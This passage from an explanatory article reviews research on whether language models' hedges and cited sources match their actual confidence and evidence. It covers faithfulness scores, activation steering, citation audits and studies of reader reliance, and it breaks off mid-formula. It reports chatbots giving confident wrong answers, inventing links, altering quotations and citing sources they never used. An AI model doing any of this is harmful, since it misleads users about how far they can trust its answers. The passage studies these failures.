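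None of these steps depends on whether the answer is correct, so a model that always gives the same wrong date still gets an internal confidence of 1.

A vaguer answer gets a higher confidence from the same knowledge because more possibilities would make it true. For example, "It opened in the 1930s" is consistent with both 1931 and 1934.

### The gap between wording and confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this comparison into a score. For each claim in an answer, they had a model estimate its decisiveness, meaning the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. The estimates for phrases such as "highly likely" broadly agreed with a survey of people. The score is

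faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

with the average taken over the claims in the answer. The plain statement "The bridge opened in 1931" has a decisiveness of 1. If the model's internal confidence is 0.725, the gap is 0.275 and the faithfulness is 0.725. Too much hedging lowers the score in the same way as too little.

A simple average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that never hedges. If its internal confidence averaged 0.8, its faithfulness score would also be 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten bands of internal confidence and weighted each band equally, which gives such a model a score of about 0.5.

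Five GPT and Gemini models answered two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, they didn't hedge at all, even when their answers varied a lot, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompts that asked for hedges where the model was uncertain raised the scores only slightly, and all but two stayed below 0.6. The best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works, but it fell to 0.53 when the prompt included sample answers.

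Those models are old, but newer ones don't seem to do much better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for the best current models and concludes that their wording follows their internal confidence only weakly.

That conclusion treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording ignores its confidence. This is right for a model that always sounds certain, but other ways of ignoring confidence score higher:

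| Wording, whatever the internal confidence | Decisiveness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always a plain statement | 1 | 0.50 |
| a random level of doubt each time | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| always "probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| always "the chances are about even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The third row, for example, assumes that readers take "probably" to mean 70%. The ten bands have midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on to 95%, and their average distance from 70% is 29 points, which gives a score of 0.71. A model could therefore beat Gemini Ultra's best result by adding "probably" to every answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trained models on hedges matched to sampled confidence, and even these models scored between 0.59 and 0.79 on the same kind of question, with only two of the six results above 0.75.

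The score should therefore be read alongside a direct comparison of wording and confidence. For two of their best results, Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against internal confidence and found only a weak correlation, so their negative conclusion holds for those models whatever one thinks of the baseline.

### Judging a model by its own usage

Decisiveness depends on what people take words to mean. A model that wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure would do badly on this measure, although its usage would be perfectly regular. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan removed the human reader from the comparison. They define the marker internal confidence of a marker E, for a model M and a dataset D, as

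MIC(E, M, D) = total internal confidence of the sentences containing E ÷ number of sentences containing E

If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the marker's value is the average, 0.7. The test is whether this value stays stable from one set of questions to another and whether different markers have different values, regardless of whether people would read "likely" as 70%.

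The study tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. These included obscure facts, science exam questions and yes-or-no judgements about whether another answer was false. The models were prompted to convey their uncertainty by hedging, with at most one marker per sentence. Another model then picked out the markers and merged close variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Sentences without a marker formed a separate category.

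This set-up limits how far the results apply to ordinary chatbot answers. The prompt asked for hedges, so an unmarked sentence is one the model left unhedged despite that request. When people simply ask a question, they get plain statements most of the time. Liu and Cohan also told the extracting model to skip phrases such as "most biographical accounts indicate", so many source attributions would count as unmarked. But "often" counted as a hedge, even though it usually changes the claim itself rather than the confidence expressed in it.

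The researchers tested whether a marker's value stays accurate on new sentences by calculating it on one part of a dataset and comparing it with the internal confidence of each new sentence containing the marker. The within-task error is the average difference for new questions from the same dataset, and the cross-task error is the average for questions from a different dataset. The spread in the table below is the standard deviation of a model's marker values within a dataset, divided by their mean. The last two columns compare the order of the markers between datasets, first with unmarked sentences included and then without them.

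| Model | Within-task error | Cross-task error | Spread | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, markers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
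| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

All 13 models had a larger error across tasks than within them. Someone who learned the values of GPT-5's markers on one task and applied them to another would misjudge its internal confidence by 26 points on average. The error for Gemini 3.1 Pro was much smaller, at 12 points, but a small error doesn't necessarily mean the markers are informative. If a model's answers nearly always agree with each other, its internal confidence will be close to 1 in almost every sentence, so any marker will predict it well.

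The spread shows how little a model's marker values differ. If they average 0.8, a spread of 0.17 means a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a spread of 0.08 means about 6 points. (Liu and Cohan's text gives the range of spreads as 0.17 to 0.29, but their table goes down to 0.08.) The models' internal confidence in single sentences generally ran from 0 to 1 within a task, but their choice of markers didn't track it very well.

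Some of Qwen3-32B's values make the problem concrete:

| Marker | Obscure facts | Science exam questions | Is this answer false? (yes or no) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

A model's internal confidence is far higher when it writes "possibly" in a science answer than when it writes "probably" in an answer about an obscure film director. The science questions are easier, and they offer four options, which leaves the model's answers less room to vary. The confidence associated with a marker therefore depends on the difficulty of the task, as accuracy did when researchers compared markers with correct answers. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between marker values and accuracy across datasets was above 0.6.

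Some hedges in the science column would also mislead an ordinary reader. People take "possible" to mean about a 42% chance on average, but Qwen3-32B agreed with its own "possibly" answers 86% of the time. Across the models they plotted, Liu and Cohan found that the markers with the highest internal confidence were the ones where human readings were furthest from that confidence, which suggests that models sometimes add these words as stock phrasing.

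In the last column, the model had only two answers to choose from. If it marked one "possibly", it usually gave the other when asked again.

### Whether a model hedges, and which hedge it picks

A reader doesn't need exact values if the order of the markers is reliable. The first results on order looked good. Qwen3-32B had a rank correlation of 0.88 between datasets, and 11 of the 13 models reached at least 0.68.

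Those 11 high figures depend heavily on including unmarked sentences in the ranking. Suppose one dataset ranks four markers in the order "likely", "probably", "might", "possibly", and another ranks them "probably", "possibly", "likely", "might". The rank correlation between these orders is 0. Adding unmarked sentences as a fifth item at the top of both rankings raises it to 0.5, although the order of the other four hasn't changed in either dataset.

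Liu and Cohan therefore repeated the analysis without the unmarked sentences. Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.76 to 0.03. The average over all 13 models fell from 0.73 to 0.39. For most of these models, much of the stable information is in whether the model hedges, and less is in which hedge it uses. The correlations for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B rose instead, one slightly and the other clearly. Size doesn't explain these exceptions, since one is among the smallest models in the study and the other is among the larger ones.

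The size of the fall calls for some caution. If six markers have a rank correlation of 0.27 between two datasets, adding a seventh that ranks first in both can raise it to 0.54 at most, well short of 0.88. The rest of the fall may come from how Liu and Cohan average over pairs of datasets, because their method gives extra weight to correlations close to 1 or −1, which are common when two datasets share only a few markers.

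Qwen3-32B's common hedges also keep their order better than 0.27 suggests. Liu and Cohan list the values of six randomly chosen markers for all 11 datasets. "Possibly" is below both "probably" and "likely" in all 11, and "might" is below both in 10. The average rank correlation for the six markers, calculated from the rounded values, is roughly 0.65. "Probably" and "likely" are nearly interchangeable. A reader of this model's output could reasonably treat those two as stronger than "possibly" and "might", but would gain little from finer distinctions. This fits Liu and Cohan's plots, in which the marker values of larger models tend to cluster around a few separate levels.

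Unmarked sentences don't always have the highest internal confidence. In GPT-5's answers to the science questions, they averaged 0.74, compared with 0.81 for sentences with "most likely" and 0.89 for those with "often". But one "often" sentence, about colder oceans being hostile to algae, had an internal confidence of only 0.25.

The study's scoring of hedged sentences may also be flawed. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the sentence received an internal confidence of 1.00. The judge assessed whether the whole sentence, including the hedge, was consistent with each new answer. Taken literally, a statement of uncertainty about Belgrade is consistent with almost any birthplace. If the judge sometimes interprets hedges literally, hedged sentences will look more confident than they should, and the differences in confidence between markers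 will look smaller than they are. The human annotators followed the same instruction as the judge, so their agreement with it doesn't rule this out. Yona and colleagues avoided the problem by first extracting the claim without its hedge.

The spread of marker values shrank in all four models when Liu and Cohan gave them a prompt that described them as having "high metacognitive sensitivity", a good sense of their own certainty. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Earlier work had found that such prompts bring the confidence people read in a model's wording closer to the model's internal confidence.

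### Why the two marker studies disagree

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* ranked markers by how often the answers containing them were right, and the average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21. Excluding unmarked sentences lowers Liu and Cohan's figure for internal confidence from 0.73 to 0.39, so those sentences account for most of the apparent difference between how well markers track internal confidence and how well they track correctness.

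Llama 3.1 8B allows the fairest comparison because it is the only model in both studies. Its markers had a correlation of 0.11 with correct answers and 0.46 with internal confidence. Excluding unmarked sentences lowers the second figure to 0.18, which leaves little difference between the two for this model.

The prompts probably matter here. In the study of correct answers, the models were told to end every reply with exactly one marker, so they had little opportunity to show confidence by leaving it out. Liu and Cohan's models could leave the marker out more easily, and whether they did so carried much of the information about their confidence.

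The remaining difference has at least two plausible causes. One is chance, which affects measured accuracy more because an answer is either right or wrong, while its internal confidence is already an average over 20 comparisons. For a marker with ten uses and an accuracy of 70%, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by about 14 points. It shifts internal confidence by nearer 5 points, judging by the variation in Qwen3-32B's answers about obscure facts. Chance can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation with correct answers stayed at 0.21 for markers with at least 100 uses.

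The other cause is that the gap between how often a model agrees with itself and how often it is correct can vary by subject. Suppose a model writes "certain" only when 95% of its repeated answers agree. If it has learned medicine from good sources and law from outdated ones, its "certain" answers might be right 90% of the time in medicine and 60% in law (invented figures). The word would indicate the same internal confidence in both subjects, but a lawyer would have less reason to trust it than a doctor would.

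### Looking for doubt inside the network

The comparisons so far are all between different parts of a model's output. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. They often treat each list as a point in space and look for a direction along which some property increases.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that corresponds to uncertain wording. They asked three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, questions from three trivia and search collections, and had a larger Llama model rate how uncertain each answer sounded. They then took the questions with the most and the least uncertain answers and recorded the activations at the last word of each question, before the model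 had written anything. For each layer, the direction is

r = (average activation before uncertain answers − average activation before certain answers) ÷ length of that difference

To test whether the direction affects the wording, they changed the activations while the model was writing:

new activation = old activation + α × r

A positive α made the answers sound more uncertain and a negative α made them sound less uncertain in all three models, though the effect was smaller in Qwen. A direction from one question collection also worked on the other two, so it isn't specific to the questions it came from.

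The experiment supports the claim that moving along this direction is enough to change the wording. Ji and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a single feature governs verbal uncertainty. Their method couldn't have revealed a second direction with a similar effect, because subtracting one average from another always produces exactly one direction.

They also checked whether the wording matched the models' internal uncertainty, which they estimated from repeated answers with a measure called semantic entropy. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates

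entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

where p is the share of answers in a group. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same, and 0.69 if they split evenly between 1931 and 1934. The average correlation between this entropy and the uncertainty of the wording was only 0.28 to 0.34 for the three small models. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.60.

The correlations are low partly because of how uncertainty was measured. On questions about obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 43% of the time, and its correlation was only 0.05. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, yet its entropy is 0 because its answers all agree. Ji and colleagues regard this as an artefact, not a failure of the model. Entropy can also overstate uncertainty, since correct answers sometimes included different extra details each time, which raised the entropy even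 though the model knew the answer.

Even so, many wrong answers combined high entropy with confident wording. Ji and colleagues trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the activations at the end of the question. These estimates alone separated Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from its other replies fairly well on two of the three collections (AUROC of 74 to 75%) but barely better than chance on the third (57%). The activations therefore contain some information about how much the answers will vary before the model writes its first word, and the wording only partly reflects it.

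They then used the direction to add doubt where the entropy was higher than the wording suggested. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average. Part of this drop came from answering less often, as refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Right answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%. On one dataset, the real direction cut confident errors from 23.3% to 19.0%, and a random direction cut them nearly as much, to 20.1%. On the other two, the real direction had a much larger effect than the random one.

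### Is the feature for hedging the feature for being unsure?

The direction that Ji and colleagues found separates questions by how the model words its answers. It could represent the model's doubt, or something closer to a tone, which the model might adopt for reasons other than doubt. For example, a medical question might activate it because the model is habitually cautious on medical topics, even if it gives the same answer every time.

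*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) offers some evidence that such features are more general than particular words. It tests the 20 internal features most strongly linked to uncertain language. In 34 cases where the model had failed to express uncertainty, boosting these features to 1.5 times their normal strength corrected 23, and 2.5 times corrected 32. Suppressing them in cases where the model had hedged properly cut the rate of uncertain wording from 99% to zero. Random features had no such effect.

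The same features also influenced whether the model answered at all. In 82 cases where the model had answered when it should have declined, amplifying these features changed 30 of the answers to "I don't know". Features that represented only the words "might" and "could" would be unlikely to have this effect.

The researchers could not turn off certainty in the same way. When they suppressed the 20 features most strongly linked to expressions of certainty, the model still sounded certain every time. A natural reading is that these models sound certain by default and hedge only when something triggers it, which fits their preference for plain statements in ordinary answers. If so, a missing hedge may mean only that nothing triggered one.

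Features of this kind are hard to compare across studies. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most of their features, even when they differ only in their random starting point. A feature labelled "hedging" in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another, so the label needs support from experiments that boost or suppress the feature.

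The evidence so far is consistent with wording and entropy being overlapping but distinct signals of uncertainty. Ji and colleagues found that combining the uncertainty of the wording with the entropy usually identified wrong answers better than either did alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts, the AUROC was 62% for wording, 71% for entropy and 76% for both. This improvement could mean that the two signals carry different information, but two noisy measurements of the same thing also do better together than separately.

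A more direct test would use only plain statements, so that the wording doesn't vary. If the hedging direction represented the model's doubt, it should be more active before plain statements that change when someone repeats the question. A second test would push the activations along the direction and ask for the bridge's opening date 20 times. If the model still gave 1931 in 18 of the 20 answers but wrote "possibly" in all of them, the direction would control how uncertain the model sounds without changing its actual uncertainty.

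## Audits of the sources that models name

Anyone can check a claim like "according to the city archive" by going to the archive, whereas testing whether a model's "probably" is informative requires asking the model many questions or looking inside it. Researchers and news organisations have checked the sources behind thousands of chatbot answers, though they haven't all checked the same thing.

Suppose a chatbot with a search tool writes "According to the city archive, the bridge opened in 1931" and links to a record. There are four things to check:

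1. Does the source exist? The link could lead to an error page, or the archive might hold no such record.
2. Does the source contain what the model attributes to it? The record may be real but give the year as 1934.
3. Does the source support the claim? The record may contain "1931" but turn out to be a construction plan from 1929, in which 1931 is only the intended opening date. A newspaper report of the opening ceremony would be much better evidence.
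4. Did the model draw on the source? Even if the link leads to that newspaper report, the model may have had the date from its training and added the link afterwards. A researcher can change the year in the report to 1934, ask again and see whether the answer changes.

When a model cites a reference for a date, readers can check whether the reference exists, contains the date and supports it. A reference that meets these conditions is useful however the model came by the date. But an evidential marks how the speaker came by the information, so the reference is a true evidential only if the model also drew on it, which readers can't check for themselves.

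### Links that lead nowhere

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, tested eight chatbots with live search on 200 excerpts from news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. Each chatbot was asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of the article each excerpt came from. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article within the first three results. The chatbots got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

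ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, never declined to answer, and signalled doubt in only 15 answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite these results as 67% wrong and 7.5% hedged, both as shares of all 200 answers. At least 119 of the 134 wrong answers (89%) had no hedge, since at most 15 could have had one.

Grok 3 answered 200 queries, and 154 of the links it gave led to error pages. It often invented the address even when it had identified the article correctly, so a dead link doesn't prove that the rest of an answer is wrong.

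The researchers pasted in a passage and asked where it came from, which people rarely do, and they ran each query only once. Some publishers also blocked some of the chatbots' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A chatbot that can't reach an article should say so, but only Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

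Models without a search tool have to produce references from their parameters. *BizSage* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such models invented between 14% and 95% of their references, so no single figure describes models in general. It also audits research agents, which are systems that search the literature and write up the results. The paper's own system had no invented references among 894, and two competitors had five and two. But about 40% of one competitor's valid references came from unrelated fields, a problem that checking only whether the references existed would have missed.

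A journalism professor, Jean-Hugues Roy, checked both the links and the content behind them. Every day in September 2025 he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link to a specific article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports the totals:

| | Links | Share of all links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given by the chatbots | 839 | 100% |
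| Led to an actual article | 311 | 37% |
| Article matched the chatbot's summary | 142 | 17% |

Another 239 links were incomplete addresses, so some of the articles they were meant to reach may have existed. Fewer than half of the working links led to an article that matched the summary.

### What the linked page contains

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 news questions. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers overall, including 72% of Gemini's, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

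That rating combines several of the checks, but the study's examples show them separately. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links that didn't exist. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it linked to doesn't contain this description. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and linked to a BBC article from 2006, which can't support a claim about 2025.

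A source can also support a claim without containing the words that the model attributes to it. A BBC article quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000" and kept the quotation marks, so the quotation was false even though the article supported the figure. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

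The journalists knew the subject well, but they had a stake in the results because their employers want more control over how AI companies use their content. Their prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This may have made the assistants more likely to credit a broadcaster, in phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources", while linking to a different outlet or to nothing. The journalists found this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

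Newer audits suggest that a system can become more accurate while its sources support its answers less often. Oumi, an AI start-up, worked with the *New York Times* to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

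Oumi used one AI model to judge whether the answers were correct and another to judge whether the sources supported each sentence. A longer overview has more sentences that could fail the second test, so longer answers could account for part of the change. Particle News reports that Google called the methodology flawed.

Another 2026 study found a similar gap between answers and links. Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники*, which relies on a Fox News report, describes how the study tested the paid versions of four chatbots with 100 questions about contested political topics. The chatbots judged between 73% and 94% of the claims correctly, depending on the chatbot and whether the claims targeted left-wing or right-wing misconceptions. But only 46% of their 419 links were valid and supported what the chatbot had written, and 104 led to pages that didn't exist.

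A chatbot can report a page's contents accurately even when the page is poor evidence. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited partisan sites that look like local newspapers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result, but readers who don't recognise a site's name can easily mistake a campaign's message for local reporting.

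### Did the model use the source?

These audits don't test whether a model drew on the pages it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain why this needs a separate test. They study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with retrieved passages in its input. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

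A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, then find a passage that agrees and cite it. This is called post-rationalization. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer looks the same as one that came from the passage. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Their citations can be useful references, but they can't be true evidentials because the answer didn't come from the cited documents.

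The researchers looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, which its developer had trained to cite sources. The model answered questions using five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. Since the phrase alone doesn't support the statement, a model that cites passages for their content shouldn't cite the altered passage for it.

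Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they didn't plant the phrase. They calculated

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the phrase − share citing it without the phrase

The table compares the two studies on questions from the same collection:

| Passage that received the phrase | Command R+, raw rate | Qwen2.5-7B, attributable rate |
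| --- | --- | --- |
| from an unrelated source | 12% | 10.8% |
| relevant, but not cited before | 57% | 14.0% |
| already cited for another statement | 55% | 13.0% |

The control matters most in the last row. If researchers count a citation anywhere in the new answer, a passage that the model already cited for something else will usually count whether or not they plant a phrase in it. With this loose count, Qwen cited the altered passage 84% of the time and the unaltered one 100% of the time. The 55% for Command R+ may be too high for the same reason, depending on how Wallat and colleagues matched citations to statements.

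The control can't explain the gap between 57% and 14.0%, because Qwen never cited those passages without the planted phrase. The counting method explains little of it, since the loose count raises Qwen's rate only to 17.8%. The models and prompts also differed. The type of text matters too, because Qwen's rate on a collection of web pages was only 2.9%.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. Their test shows only that about one in seven moves when someone plants a phrase from the claim in another passage. The original citation may still have been faithful, and a citation that doesn't move may point to a passage the model didn't need. They also acknowledge another explanation, that the altered passage does contain words from the claim and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages.

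In the researchers' example, Qwen names Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cites an article about him. After they add "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, Qwen cites that summary instead. The researchers argue that a careful reader would find those words and be reassured. But a reader who checked whether the summary supports the claim would notice that it never mentions the film, and wouldn't need to know how Qwen chose its source.

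The same study tested three search agents that other researchers had built by training Qwen to give correct answers. None post-rationalized reliably less than the original model, and one post-rationalized slightly more on the web pages. The study could probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so training for correct answers is unlikely to have made the citations much more faithful.

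*Cited but Unused* (2026) changes the information in the passages. For the bridge, this would mean replacing 1931 with 1934 throughout, including in the titles. If the model then answers 1934, it used the passages, and if it still answers 1931, the method classes the date as memorised. This is more direct than planting a phrase because it tests where the answer comes from, not just which passage the model cites.

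Both outcomes are still open to interpretation. A model that switches to 1934 follows the passages when they conflict with its memory, but it may not have needed them when the two agreed. A model that sticks to 1931 may have taken the altered record into account and still kept its original answer. Wallat and colleagues accept that a model with a faithful citation may fall back on its memory once someone changes the document, whereas *Cited but Unused* would count 1931 as memorised.

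Another option is to remove a document and see whether the answer or its citations change, as *ProvenAI* (2026) does. This test can miss influence. If two passages both give the year 1931, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model used both.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't settle the matter. It looks for the parts of the network that influence citations and reports that manipulating them can produce missing citations. This is good evidence about what makes a model cite, but different parts may take the answer from the document.

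A log of the pages a system opened would rule out some false attributions, because a model can't have consulted a page during a conversation if it never opened it. CJR has reported that chatbots sometimes fail to search the web even for questions about current events. The links shown to readers are a poor substitute for a log. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that the pages a system visits can differ from those it cites.

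### Are answers with named sources right more often?

None of the audits compares the accuracy of answers that name a source with that of answers that don't, though the EBU study comes closest. The four assistants it tested had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers, but sourcing problems in 15% to 72%. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers and was about as accurate as the others, so an assistant's record on sourcing was a poor guide to its accuracy. The journalists' ratings could also show whether Gemini's answers with links were more accurate than its answers without them, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

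Forum AI, a start-up, studied four chatbots using more than 3,100 questions and reported that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were among the most likely to contain hidden errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company's own AI model graded the answers, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If confirmed, one possible explanation is that difficult questions lead to both more citations and more mistakes.

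When nearly every answer has links, readers could learn more from whether the linked pages support the answer than from the presence of links. In the February test of Google's AI Overviews, 91% of answers were correct, and the sources fully supported 44% of those. If the sources also fully supported 20% of the wrong answers (an invented figure), 96% of the supported answers would be correct, compared with 88% of the rest. But readers have to open the pages to check for support, and by then they can usually take the answer directly from them.

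A model that can name a real source without retrieval may have learned more about the subject, and so may be right more often. The figures on invented references don't test this, because they measure whether the references exist, not whether the answers are correct.

The audits also do not compare "studies show" with the name of a particular study. Gemini's unsupported "according to" phrases are only a partial substitute, because they name a broadcaster whose material the prompts had requested. A direct test would put the same factual questions to a model many times and sort the answers by whether they name a specific source, mention an unnamed one or give none. Researchers would then need to compare accuracy within each question, because well-documented subjects have more sources to name and are also easier to get right.

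## What readers take the markers to mean, and systems built on those readings

Few readers will check an archive or ask a chatbot the same question twenty times. Most will read "it probably opened in 1931" and decide from that whether to use the date. How much "probably" helps them depends on what they take it to mean. Psychologists were studying how people interpret such words long before chatbots existed.

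### Probability words between people

Researchers usually ask people what number a word stands for. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Vogel and colleagues averaged the answers from earlier studies for 35 expressions. The averages, which Eikema and colleagues reproduce, rise in a roughly straight line from "impossible" to "definite".

Average readings conceal wide disagreement. For "possible", readings range from 17% to 89%. Some of this may come from the meaning of the word. Ulmer and colleagues describe a theory in which a probability word is true whenever the chance of the event exceeds some threshold. If the threshold for "possible" is low, the word is also true of an event that is 89% likely. Listeners who settle on about 40% presumably assume the speaker would have said "likely" if the chance were higher, and not everyone will assume this.

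Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, measured the disagreement with 94 people in the United States. They read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and gave the probability from Maria's point of view, in steps of five from 0 to 100. The statements were ones that nobody could check, so that participants' own knowledge wouldn't interfere. As a group, they put the 14 phrases in a sensible order. But an individual answer had only a 17.6% chance of matching that of a randomly chosen participant, and a typical person's average for a phrase was about nine points from the group's. (Each person saw each phrase only twice, so some of those nine points are noise.)

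The topic also affects what probability people take an expression to mean. In research reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. They also took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. The higher estimate for deafness can be reasonable, because people hedge more when the consequences are serious. A patient who hears "possible deafness" may be allowing for a doctor who is softening bad news.

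### How people act on a model's markers

How people use an answer matters more than the number they would assign to it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI agent answered hard questions about capital cities. In the version that showed only the opening of each answer, people relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening was plain or contained a strengthener. When it contained a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People were divided on openings that fell between weakeners and the other two.

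In the other versions, new groups of 25 saw whole answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

One group saw a strengthener with every right answer and a weakener with every wrong one. They chose correctly 97% of the time and hardly ever made a mistake after about 20 rounds. This shows that readers can use markers very well when the markers are perfect, but no real model's markers are. The researchers removed the 20% of participants who performed worst, to exclude people who weren't trying, which will have raised the scores.

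A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners, although only 66% of those answers were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance. But under the game's rules, relying on an answer is the better choice whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so someone who knew the 66% figure should have relied on all of them.

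This group did not fully regain its trust in Marvin. In the last 30 rounds Marvin's markers were perfect again, but the group chose correctly only 86% of the time. They now relied on a few more answers with weakeners (9%, against 3% in the comparison group), but that would account for only four or five of the 14 missing points. Most of the shortfall must have come from people looking up confident answers that were right. A third group, which had seen five right answers with weakeners in the early rounds, recovered almost completely, scoring 98%. Misplaced strengtheners therefore did more lasting harm than misplaced weakeners, at least over 50 rounds.

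Zhou and colleagues took Marvin's phrases from models available in 2023. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar test with phrases from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs (English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese) and showed them openings in both languages. In English, participants relied on strengtheners 66% of the time, well below the earlier figure, and on plain openings even more often.

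The participants and the phrases had both changed, so the drop doesn't show that people have become warier of confident chatbots. The "strong" category in the newer study contained only expressions of near-total certainty, such as "I am 100% sure it is", which some readers may find less convincing than a bare answer. The categories also aren't very firm, since the three English-speaking annotators who sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

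Rathi and colleagues combine reliance with accuracy in a measure of risk:

overreliance risk = share of strengtheners people rely on × share of answers with strengtheners that are wrong

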